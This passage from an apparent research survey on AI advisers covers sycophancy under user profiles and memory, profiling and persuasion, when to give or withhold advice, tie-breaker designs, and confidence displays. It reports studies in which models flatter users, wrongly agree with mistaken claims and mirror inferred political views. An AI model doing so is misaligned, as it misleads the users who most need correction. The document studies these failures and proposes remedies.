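Suppose a tenant wants to leave early, and the right advice depends on whether the lease has a fixed end date. If 80% of such tenants have one and the adviser assumes this tenant does too, it will be right 80% of the time. Asking first would make it right every time, provided the tenant knows, a gain of 20 percentage points. If 99% had one, the gain would be a single point, probably too little to justify the interruption. Asking would gain nothing if the advice were the same for both kinds of lease, even if the adviser had no idea which kind the tenant had.

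The earlier BALAR results on clinical cases suggest that good questions can help a lot. Questions can fill in facts that users know they have left out, but users can't report a blind spot, a kind of case they regularly get wrong without noticing. To find blind spots, the adviser has to watch how the user answers or decides.

### When the user model leads to flattery

Knowing a user's views can help an adviser correct those views or tell the user what they want to hear. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with or flatter users when it isn't warranted.

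Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured it with the real chat histories of 38 students, who had used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it 90 messages on average. They took ten personal conflicts from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They then had five models respond to each conflict, with or without a student's history, and counted how often the reply failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong:

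| Model | Without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three models, the memory profile had a much larger effect than the chat history it summarised. Jain and colleagues suspect this was because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more agreeable after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user, so some of the increase may come from long context alone.

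They also had models explain political topics and asked the students how closely the explanations matched their own views. The chat history affected these ratings only when the model had guessed the student's politics correctly, and then it raised them by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. A more accurate model of the user can therefore increase this kind of mirroring.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured undeserved agreement separately from deserved agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, labelled whether each claim held up, and counted how often a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. Somebody else's profile made little difference.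 The rate rose in every model, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

The increase was the same whether the stakes were medium or high. The models also gave in more often to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without any profile, they wrongly went along with 34% of these users' messages, compared with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement. Models may therefore be least likely to correct the people who most need it. Because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the messages to tempt models into agreeing with these users, the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

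Several newer tests look at memory in more detail. *OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes between agreeing with a false fact, confirming a memory the system doesn't have, and endorsing an exaggerated value. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) checks whether a system chooses correctly between using a memory, limiting its influence, updating it, and ignoring it. *PersistBench* (2026) covers questions with a neutral, factual answer, which a stored opinion should not affect.

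### Profiling and steering

A user model can also benefit someone other than the user. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro could infer people's level of education with 51% accuracy from the advertisements they had seen, compared with 34% for human annotators. For employment, the figures were 53% and 38%. Months of conversation with an adviser could reveal far more, and the company that runs the adviser could use the information to sell things. Three of the people who tried the dashboard worried about this.

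The profile can also determine what users see. Participants could notice this only because the dashboard let them change the profile and compare answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set their socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day plan. Three others found that answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male.

Deliberate persuasion needs the same abilities as good advice. *IP-Dialog* (2025), a benchmark for personalised chatbots, has models infer traits such as income, personality and health from past conversations, then use them in tasks that include giving advice and developing persuasive arguments suited to the user. Neither profiling accuracy nor skill at such tasks measures how far a system can change someone's mind. But a designer can't give an adviser the ability to tailor advice without also giving it the ability to tailor persuasion, so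 protection for users has to come from limits on what the system stores and how it may use that information.

### Remedies and their evidence

Showing people the user model has been tested more directly with users than the other remedies, though with only 19 people. These dashboard users strongly wanted to see what the chatbot assumed about them (6.1 on a seven-point scale) and to be able to change it (6.0). Some also found seeing the assumptions uncomfortable, particularly when they were wrong. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the dashboard led to better decisions, and users could also edit their profiles to make the chatbot agree with them more.

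Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for correction, but haven't tested a system that does so. They measured the 7-point increase by comparing results with and without the profile, so leaving it out would undo the increase. However, the system would first have to recognise that the user is wrong, and it might also need the profile to explain the mistake in terms the user understands. One solution might be to judge the claim without the profile and use it only to write the explanation.

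Other remedies change how a system makes its memories. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems led to more sycophancy than plain chat histories did, and that much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from conversations. The paper proposes keeping both the user's and the assistant's sides of the conversation, or summarising the history. Keeping both sides makes sense because notes based only on the user's words would preserve a mistaken claim and lose the assistant's correction.

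Developers can also look for the problem in training. They often have one language model grade another's replies, using a written guide. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write guides for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". After training with guides that rewarded these values, a small Llama model wrongly agreed with 39.9% of the test messages, compared with 36.9% after training with guides that rewarded the opposite values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects. Even so, developers can read the guides before training with little effort.

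A team can check its adviser by giving it the same claims with no profile, with the user's profile and with someone else's. The profile may reasonably change the reply's examples, vocabulary and length, but it shouldn't change whether the adviser accepts a false claim. The test also needs true claims, because an adviser that rejected every claim would pass a test of only false ones.

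## Deciding when to give advice

When the ear software disagrees with a doctor, showing its label could correct a mistake or cause one, and the doctor will spend time considering the label either way. In each case, an adviser can weigh the chance of correcting a mistake against the chance of causing one and the time taken, and withhold its advice when the likely benefit is too small.

When a user and a system disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let p be the probability that the system is right, a the probability that the user accepts its advice, V how much better a right decision is than a wrong one, and c the cost of the interruption. Without advice, the user is right with probability 1 − p. Accepting the advice changes this to p, an improvement of 2p − 1. The user accepts with probability a, and the interruption costs c whatever the user does, so:

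value of advice = a(2p − 1)V − c

Suppose the user accepts 40% of the advice and 20 interruptions do as much harm as one wrong decision, so a = 0.4 and c = 0.05V. If p is 0.7, the advice is worth 0.4 × 0.4V − 0.05V = 0.11V, and the adviser should give it. If p is 0.55, the advice is worth 0.4 × 0.1V − 0.05V = −0.01V, so the adviser should stay silent, even though the system is more likely to be right than the user. The advice breaks even when p is about 0.56.

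The value of p has to come from cases where the user and the system disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed ten data sets in which the AI was right in 77% of all cases but in only about 62% of those where it disagreed with people. A team that used the overall accuracy for p would build a system that gives advice too often.

With more than two possible answers, the system and the user can both be wrong. The term 2p − 1 then becomes the probability that the system is right minus the probability that the user is right. A model trained to predict the user's errors, like the one for chess blunders, can help estimate the user's probability of being right.

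### When users accept right and wrong advice at different rates

The formula assumes that users accept right and wrong advice equally often. Without that assumption, it becomes:

value of advice = (p × share of right advice accepted − (1 − p) × share of wrong advice accepted)V − c

Advice that is usually right can still do harm if the system's errors look more plausible than its corrections. Suppose the probability p that the advice is right is 0.7, but the user accepts 30% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice. If accepting right advice gains V and accepting wrong advice loses V, the advice is worth (0.21 − 0.24)V = −0.03V on average, even before accounting for the interruption.

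People usually do better than that. In the ten data sets, they accepted 34% of the right advice that contradicted them and 20% of the wrong advice. (For some data sets, Berger and colleagues had to infer these rates by comparing a group that had advice with one that did not, so they are approximate.) With p at 0.62 and c at 0.05V, advice is worth about 0.08V. At these acceptance rates, advising is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.46. The adviser can be wrong slightly more often than the user and still help, because the user filters out some of its mistakes.

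Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise, splits this behaviour into two parts:

discrimination = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

bias = −½ × (z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted))

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 34% becomes −0.41 and 20% becomes −0.84. Discrimination measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and 0 means they can't. A positive bias means they tend to reject both right and wrong advice. The average rates give a discrimination of 0.43, which is poor, and a bias of 0.63.

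Bias and poor discrimination need different remedies. If the same people lost their bias but became no better at telling right advice from wrong, they would accept about 59% of right advice and 41% of wrong advice. Advice would then add about 20 right decisions per 100 conflicts instead of 13. In one data set, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have gained simply by accepting more advice. In another, people judging whether book reviews were positive were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their bias was already close to neutral, so they could gain much only by getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Adding explanations did not consistently increase or decrease either bias or discrimination.

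### Learning from past decisions when to advise

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) is an early test of selective advice. In it, 1,096 online workers estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Each worker judged 50 defendants and gave a first estimate before any advice appeared. The advice was a risk estimate from an algorithm trained on 47,141 past cases.

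A separate model, the advising policy, decided whether to show the person the algorithm's estimate. It had learned from 6,250 estimates that other people made in an earlier experiment. From the facts of the case, the person's estimate and the algorithm's estimate, it predicted whether the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the truth than the person's. This amounts to the value rule, except that it ignores the downside of interrupting the person and whether they will accept the advice.

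Noti and Chen scored each final estimate as 1 − error², where the error is the distance between the estimate and the outcome (1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not). An estimate of 30% for someone who kept to the terms scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| When people saw the advice | Quadratic score | Advice copied exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
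| When the policy expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Exactly when the algorithm was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72.3% |

People did better with selective advice than with constant advice, but the difference was much smaller than that between constant advice and none. The learned policy showed the advice for 37% of the defendants, and in 74% of cases it correctly judged whether the algorithm was closer than the person. The last row shows how much a better policy could add, using one that knows the outcomes in advance. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, slightly better than people with the learned policy, but those people did better on a second measure that penalises large errors less.

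Constant advice also changed how people judged cases before they saw the advice. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. People without advice predicted zero for 10.5% of defendants, and those estimates were more accurate than their estimates overall. People who always saw the algorithm's estimate came to imitate it and almost stopped predicting zero, while those with selective advice still did so 11% of the time.

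However, selective advice improved the score while making one type of error more common. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, selective advice reduced the share wrongly rated high risk from 38% to 23% among defendants who kept to their terms, but raised the share wrongly rated low risk from 42% to 51% among those who broke them. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is, which the quadratic score does not take into account.

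A policy that predicts when the algorithm is closer to the truth may still not predict when advice will improve the user's decision. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) estimate that improvement directly in *Should I stay or should I show?* They take cases that some people judged with advice and others without, and train a separate model for each condition to predict people's errors. For a new case, the estimated value of advice is the predicted error without advice minus the predicted error with it. If the adviser can give advice only a limited number of times, it should choose the cases with the largest positive values.

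They tested this on existing judgements of whether emails were fraudulent. Always showing the AI's answer lowered people's accuracy from about 79% to 76%, while showing it for at most 30% of the emails raised accuracy to about 81%. Showing it for the emails that a classifier was least sure about never did better than giving no advice, since advice does not necessarily help with hard cases.

They then ran live tests with 545 people, in which either the policy chose when to show advice or users requested it themselves. People identified noisy images more accurately when the policy chose (80% against 77%), but there was no clear difference on emails (82% against 83%). One likely reason is that people followed 96% of the advice they had asked for on emails but only 85% of the advice that arrived unrequested. An adviser that waits to be asked may therefore do just as well if its users know when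 they need help, but it can't help them when they don't realise they need it.

### Adapting the rule to one expert

Noti and Chen's policy treats people the same if they give the same estimate for the same case. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) adapts the policy to each expert by also accounting for their skill, when they tend to accept advice, and the burden of making them reconsider.

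The expert first works through practice cases with an ordinary adviser. For each case, the team records the expert's decision, how confident they were, and whether they accepted advice that contradicted them. A model trained on these records predicts how likely the expert is to accept advice, given their own confidence and the confidence the system displays. The team also decides how many interruptions one corrected mistake is worth. Their program, TeamRules, then searches for the set of if-then rules that would add the most value for this expert. It shows a rule's advice only if the expected value is positive.

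One test simulated an overconfident doctor who diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90% of men and 60% of women but was 97.5% confident in every diagnosis. One corrected diagnosis was worth up to ten interruptions. TeamRules directed 65% of its advice at women, although most of the patients were men. For women, its advice was more accurate and more confident than that of an adviser trained only for accuracy, and the doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept it.

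For a second simulated doctor, a missed disease counted as a loss of 3 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. If interruptions add no loss and the doctor accepts right and wrong advice equally often, an adviser following the value rule should suggest a disease that the doctor has ruled out whenever its probability is above 25%, because right advice avoids a loss of 3 and wrong advice adds a loss of 1. It should suggest that a patient diagnosed as ill is healthy only if it is more than 75% sure. TeamRules learned to behave much like this. It nearly always suggested disease, and only 35% of the advice that contradicted the doctor was right. Yet it reduced the average loss per patient by 0.122, compared with 0.002 for the ordinary adviser. The number of wrong diagnoses rose by 17.6%, almost entirely because of false alarms.

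This study shows well why accuracy is the wrong target for an adviser, but its evidence is largely simulated. Wolczynski and colleagues used data on heart patients, loan applicants and fictional employees, and based their simulated experts on earlier studies of how people accept advice. No real expert used TeamRules. The simulation also leaves out loss of patience: a real doctor who found that two-thirds of the objections were wrong might well start to ignore them all.

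A system that chooses advice partly by how persuasive it will be could also learn to state whatever confidence gets its advice accepted. TeamRules avoids this by always reporting the share of training cases in which the rule was right. Noti and Chen avoid it by separating the algorithm that makes the estimate from the policy that decides whether to show it, so only accuracy shapes the estimate. Designers should use one of these protections.

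### How today's advice affects tomorrow's

The value rule treats each case separately, but users' willingness to accept advice can change with experience. In their random condition, Noti and Chen found what they called a scarcity effect, in which people who happened to receive less advice followed it more closely.

A newer experiment found that it depends on the user. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed eight personal finance decisions by each of 455 people. For half of them, roughly, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle. The advice was always sound. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice:

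| | Constant advice | Advice withheld twice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as most expert | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The drop among the less confident people could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups probably isn't. People's self-rated expertise mattered, but their actual accuracy made no detectable difference. The silence also seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of advice more than it increased acceptance. When their first answer was wrong, self-rated experts who received constant advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later.

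Wolczynski and colleagues think silence spares experts the effort of reconciling advice with their own judgement. The experts did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

A small loss of attention can outweigh a small benefit from advice. Suppose that giving advice now is worth 0.01V but makes the user 1 percentage point less likely to accept advice on each of the next ten disagreements, where p is 0.7. The future loss is 10 × 0.01 × 0.4V = 0.04V, so the adviser should not give the advice. *When not to help* (2025) models an adviser that withholds advice in this way to keep its user engaged, but assumes that the advice is always right. The reasoning suits minor matters such as style suggestions, but a hospital could hardly withhold a useful warning about one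 patient to make the doctor listen more carefully about the next.

### Choosing the moment

In the experiments so far, advice came at a fixed point, after the user's first judgement. An adviser that works alongside someone who is writing or programming also has to decide when to give advice, which means weighing the benefits against uncertainty and interruption. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) traces this approach to work by Horvitz in 1999. The paper's shop assistant system can choose from five actions, one of which is to stay silent.

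How disruptive an interruption is can change from minute to minute. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes interviews with 24 software developers, who found the same code suggestion helpful at a natural pause and disruptive while they were typing. But if the adviser waits for a pause, the user may decide before the advice arrives. Suppose the advice is worth 0.16V without any disruption, and interrupting reduces its value by 0.10V now but only 0.02V at the next pause. Advising now is worth 0.06V. Waiting is worth 0.14V if the decision is still open at the pause and nothing if it isn't, so waiting is better if the chance that the decision will still be open is more than 43%.

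Current systems sometimes give advice too early and sometimes too late. In the group chats studied in *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), language models tended to speak too early. *Pro²Assist* (2026) tests an assistant that watches people carry out tasks such as cooking and gives them step-by-step instructions. The paper reports unneeded interruptions in the middle of a step, but one participant who already knew the task also complained of having to wait for instructions on short, simple steps. Experienced users may need advice sooner as well as less often.

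A writer who pauses may be stuck, thinking or rereading, so a pause is an ambiguous signal. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) therefore let 16 people set the timing of suggestions themselves for a week. Each user chose an event, such as a pause or the end of a sentence, and described a condition in words, such as a claim that lacks evidence. The system offered a suggestion only when both applied. People still ignored many suggestions to keep their flow, but they minded the suggestions less when these appeared as small visual cues and did not tell them what to do. Designers can therefore make interruptions less bothersome as well as time them better. The study did not measure whether the writing improved.

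### Independent judgements with a tie-breaker

The value rule tries to accommodate users who judge advice poorly. Berger and colleagues instead propose the hybrid confirmation tree, which doesn't ask users to judge advice. A person and an AI system each make a judgement without seeing the other's. If they agree, their shared judgement is the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's judgement either, breaks the tie.

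The tree was more accurate than ordinary advice on all ten data sets, which contain over 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, growths in the bowel, deepfakes, news headlines and other matters. Its advantage ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and was 4.45 points overall. The tree needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases.

The gain comes from the tie-breaker accepting the AI's right answers more often than advised people do. On average, the person and the AI disagree on about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 21 of these. Advised people accept right advice 34% of the time and reject wrong advice 80% of the time, so they get about 7 + 10.5 = 17.5 of the conflicts right. A tie-breaker sides with the AI in 71% of the conflicts where it is right and against it in 47% of those where it is wrong, and so gets about 15 + 6 = 21 right. Unlike the tie-breaker, advised people have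 already committed to an answer, and people rarely abandon an answer they have committed to.

Keeping the judgements independent has other advantages. The team needs no user model or training data. People keep practising the task, which may protect their skills, and their judgements can't shift towards the AI's, as happened with the zero-risk estimates. The design also saves scarce experts' time, since a senior doctor would see only the cases on which a junior colleague and the system disagree. Even the most accurate third of people did 1.9 points better in the tree than with advice, and the least accurate third did 8 points better.

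The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the tree brings in a second person while the advised person works alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra opinion rather than from the independence. The AI was right in 21 of the 34 conflicts, so on these averages always following it would have been as accurate as asking a tie-breaker. The second person is therefore most useful where the AI is weaker than people, or where a person has to approve every decision. Berger and colleagues also built the trees afterwards from judgements people had made alone, so they have not shown how tie-breakers behave when they know their vote settles a dispute.

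The tree fails when people are bad at the task. When the AI also gave explanations, the tree beat advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and lost in three. All three losses were on the fake hotel reviews, where a human tie-breaker does little better than chance.

A tie-breaker helps only if they would be right in more of the conflicts than the advised user. In the ear experiment, the advised doctors ended up right in 412 of their 499 conflicts with the software, or 83%. Unaided doctors were right in 64% of all readings, and probably in fewer of the disputed ones, so advising the doctors was clearly better than having an unaided doctor break the ties.

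### Limiting harm without a user model

In a conversation, each reply can change what the user thinks and asks next, and a user model fitted to single decisions may not describe this. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on the system's errors without modelling the user.

In each round, the user lists the answers they consider possible, and the system responds with its own list. The method controls two kinds of error. Harm occurs when the user's list contains the right answer and the system's list leaves it out. A failure of complementarity occurs when the user's final list lacks the right answer and the system doesn't supply it. (Users can define both errors differently.)

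The system gives every possible answer a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and lists those whose score is below a threshold. Answers that the user has already listed have one threshold, and new answers have another. After each case, once the truth is known, the method adjusts both:

new threshold = old threshold + step × (error − target)

Here the error is 1 if it occurred and 0 if not, and the threshold can't fall below 0. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.1, one error raises the threshold by 0.095, so that the system lists more answers, and each case without an error lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one case in 20 has an error. Noorani and colleagues prove that after T cases:

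error rate ≤ target + (1 + step) / (step × T)

In this example, the limit is 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000. This limit holds however users behave, even if they change their habits or learn to distrust the system.

In a test of the method, 50 people saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained. Each guess was a range of three numbers, which they could revise after seeing the system's list. The lists affected what people decided. In one version, people who had included the right number dropped it 35.3% of the time when the system left it out, but only 5.1% of the time when the system included it. In another version, people who had missed the right number found it 35.8% of the time when the system listed it and 6.4% of the time when it did not.

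But the guarantee covers the lists, not those decisions. A system could satisfy it by listing every possible answer, which would be harmless but useless, so the system's value still depends on how good the probabilities are. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so errors could still be frequent for one group of patients. The method needs a fixed set of possible answers and must be given the right one after every case, which rules out much of what people ask chatbots about.

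### Which design fits

The value rule suits work with many similar decisions, such as software-assisted checks of routine scans, where one user decides alone and the team has records of the errors that users and the system make. If the records cover users in general but not this one, Giacchetta and colleagues' direct estimate of the average benefit is the safer version. For people who are new to a task and rely on advice, constant advice may be better than either, if interruptions do little harm and the system is much more accurate than they are.

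A tie-breaker suits decisions that can wait for a second competent person who has the relevant facts, such as reading a mammogram. If the first doctor has examined the patient and the second sees only the scan, the second doctor's vote could overrule what the first learned from the examination, which neither the second doctor nor the AI knows. On average across the ten data sets, a tie-breaker gets about 10 more conflicts right per 100 than an advised user does. By the same arithmetic as before, a second opinion is worth buying if it costs less than about a tenth of what a wrong decision costs.

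Limits on the system's lists suit repeated exchanges about questions that have a known range of answers and can be settled quickly, such as diagnoses that a laboratory test confirms within days. They are particularly useful for a new service, which has no records to build a user model from. Once the service has collected enough cases, the team can estimate how often its users accept right and wrong advice and add the value rule, while keeping the limit on harm in case those estimates are wrong.

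## Helping the user predict what the system will do and when it is wrong

Users have to decide whether to believe a system's advice. A doctor using ear software, for example, could judge its advice better after learning that it often goes wrong when wax hides part of the eardrum. Designers try to teach users such things by showing a confidence score or a written chain of reasoning. Users often say these displays help, but people can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict it. A stricter test is whether they can predict what the system will answer and on which cases it will be wrong.

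### Scoring a user's predictions

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can predict a system's answers. To find out whether an explanation improves it, researchers show people a question with the system's answer and explanation, then ask what the system would answer to a related question. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a system correctly answers that dolphins swim and explains that "all aquatic animals swim". A user who believes this will expect it to say that starfish swim too. With some invented follow-up questions, the scoring works like this:

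| Follow-up question | User's prediction | System's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sharks swim? | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Do starfish swim? | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Do corals swim? | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Do eagles fly? | Can't tell | Yes | Not counted |

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed two measures for this test. Precision is how often the user's predictions come true, which in this example is one time in three. Generality is how wide a range of new questions the explanation helps the user predict. If the system had explained that dolphins swim by beating their tails, the user would have made a prediction only about sharks. That explanation would have been more precise but less general.

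People who know a subject can often predict an accurate system by working out the right answer themselves, so a high score may have nothing to do with the explanation. The usual remedy is to test people twice:

gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Explanations helped most when they contained a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. Some were persuasive but irrelevant, and led people to abandon correct predictions. If confidence rises this much more than accuracy, a team should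 assume that its explanations are mostly reassuring people.

Testing people is slow, so many researchers instead have a language model predict what the system will do. This can badly overstate how much explanations help. In the same study, explanations raised a stronger language model's prediction accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker one's by about 31. On the cases people also judged, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

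An explanation can also improve users' predictions by giving them information about the case rather than the system. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had GPT-5-mini predict how three small models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Seeing Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved its predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points. But the same reasoning improved its predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the gain probably came from information about the passage. A team can check for this by giving some users another system's explanation of the same case.

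Measuring how well users predict failures requires a different score. The ear software was right on 95 of 100 photographs, so a doctor who expected it to be right every time would be correct 95% of the time but foresee none of its errors. It's better to ask users to rate how likely each answer is to be right, then measure how often a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, as Shi and colleagues did for confidence. Guessing gives a score of 50%, however accurate the system is.

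### What people expect of AI

Nobody can test a general-purpose chatbot on everything, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations, using questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

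For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a system answered one didn't change people's predictions about whether it would answer the other correctly. People were more likely to revise their predictions after a wrong answer. A model that Vafa and colleagues trained to predict these revisions put the average chance of one at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People also seemed to expect less of a system on harder questions after it failed an easy one, but success on an easy question changed their expectations little.

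MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that participants generalised well about other people but much worse about language models, whose strengths don't follow human patterns of expertise. Llama 2, for example, correctly tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on an almost identical one. Experience may not correct users' expectations quickly, since *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they didn't.

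Wrong expectations matter because they determine what people use a system for:

accuracy in use = sum of (share of the user's questions that are of this kind × system's accuracy on this kind)

Vafa and colleagues imagine one system that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first system asks it only arithmetic questions and always gets right answers. The second system's user assumes it is good at all mathematics. If this user asks 10 questions in each of the three subjects, they get 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, an accuracy of 67%. Yet the second system is at least as good as the first on every question. Whether its user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

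Vafa and colleagues also report that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence is weak. GPT-4 scored lowest of eight models for a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure, but all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392. The scores also came from a statistical model of people's beliefs, and the language models are now old. The results are better evidence that the more capable models were no easier to predict.

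People can also expect too little of a system. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

It is less clear how much people mind when a system fails at something easy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use it themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the tool failed on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents when it failed on the most complex, a difference that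 could be due to chance.

When a tool succeeded five times in ten instead of nine, its expected value fell from 45 cents a try to 25, but bids fell by only 6 cents. People had to write their own prompts, though, and may have doubted their ability to do so.

Failures on easy cases did lower ratings more in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025). Participants lowered their rating of an AI by about 30 points when it missed a barely visible person near the tracks, and by about 12 more when the person was easy to see. They were rating the system, whereas participants in the diagram experiment were deciding whether to pay for it, so failing on an easy case may harm a system's reputation more than it changes what people do.

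Users also have expectations about what a system will infer from their words. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. The professionals gave the colleague goals and room to explore, but gave the AI step-by-step orders because they expected it to follow instructions literally and miss the intention. An adviser that infers its users' goals, as CLIPS does, may therefore surprise them, so it should show them what it has assumed.

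### Showing how confident the system is

A system may have useful information about its own reliability that its users never see. When a language model answers a question, it assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these give a rough measure of its confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this hidden measure with people's judgements. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

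| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People's confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

People were only slightly better than guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Most of them knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time.

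In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People had the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began "I am sure". They also had more confidence in longer explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones 34. The extra words didn't help people spot errors. Across the three models, people told right answers from wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, only the answer and a statement of confidence.

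To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, for instance where a low-confidence answer had begun "I am not sure". In these ratings, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. This is encouraging, but nobody used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to trust the wording more, or stop noticing it.

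How well this remedy works depends on how accurate the confidence measure is. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared models' internal probabilities with the confidence they stated in words. The internal probabilities had a lower average squared error for every model, though the difference was small for GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10). In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 was one of the two most accurate models, but its stated confidence had no detectable relationship with whether its answers were right.

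A team should check the system's confidence measure on its own cases before showing it to users. If 95% of answers marked "sure" are right, compared with 60% of those marked "not sure", the label can help users decide which answers to trust. If the figures are 85% and 83%, the label will only make users accept some answers and reject others for no good reason.

### Showing the system's reasoning

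Many chatbots now show a version of the reasoning that comes before an answer. In principle, this should help users who have information the system lacks, because they can see what it considered and what it missed. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers.

Each participant studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For each candidate, they decided whether to hire, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, the participant and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also had a rating of personality fit, which counted for more than either other rating. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating.

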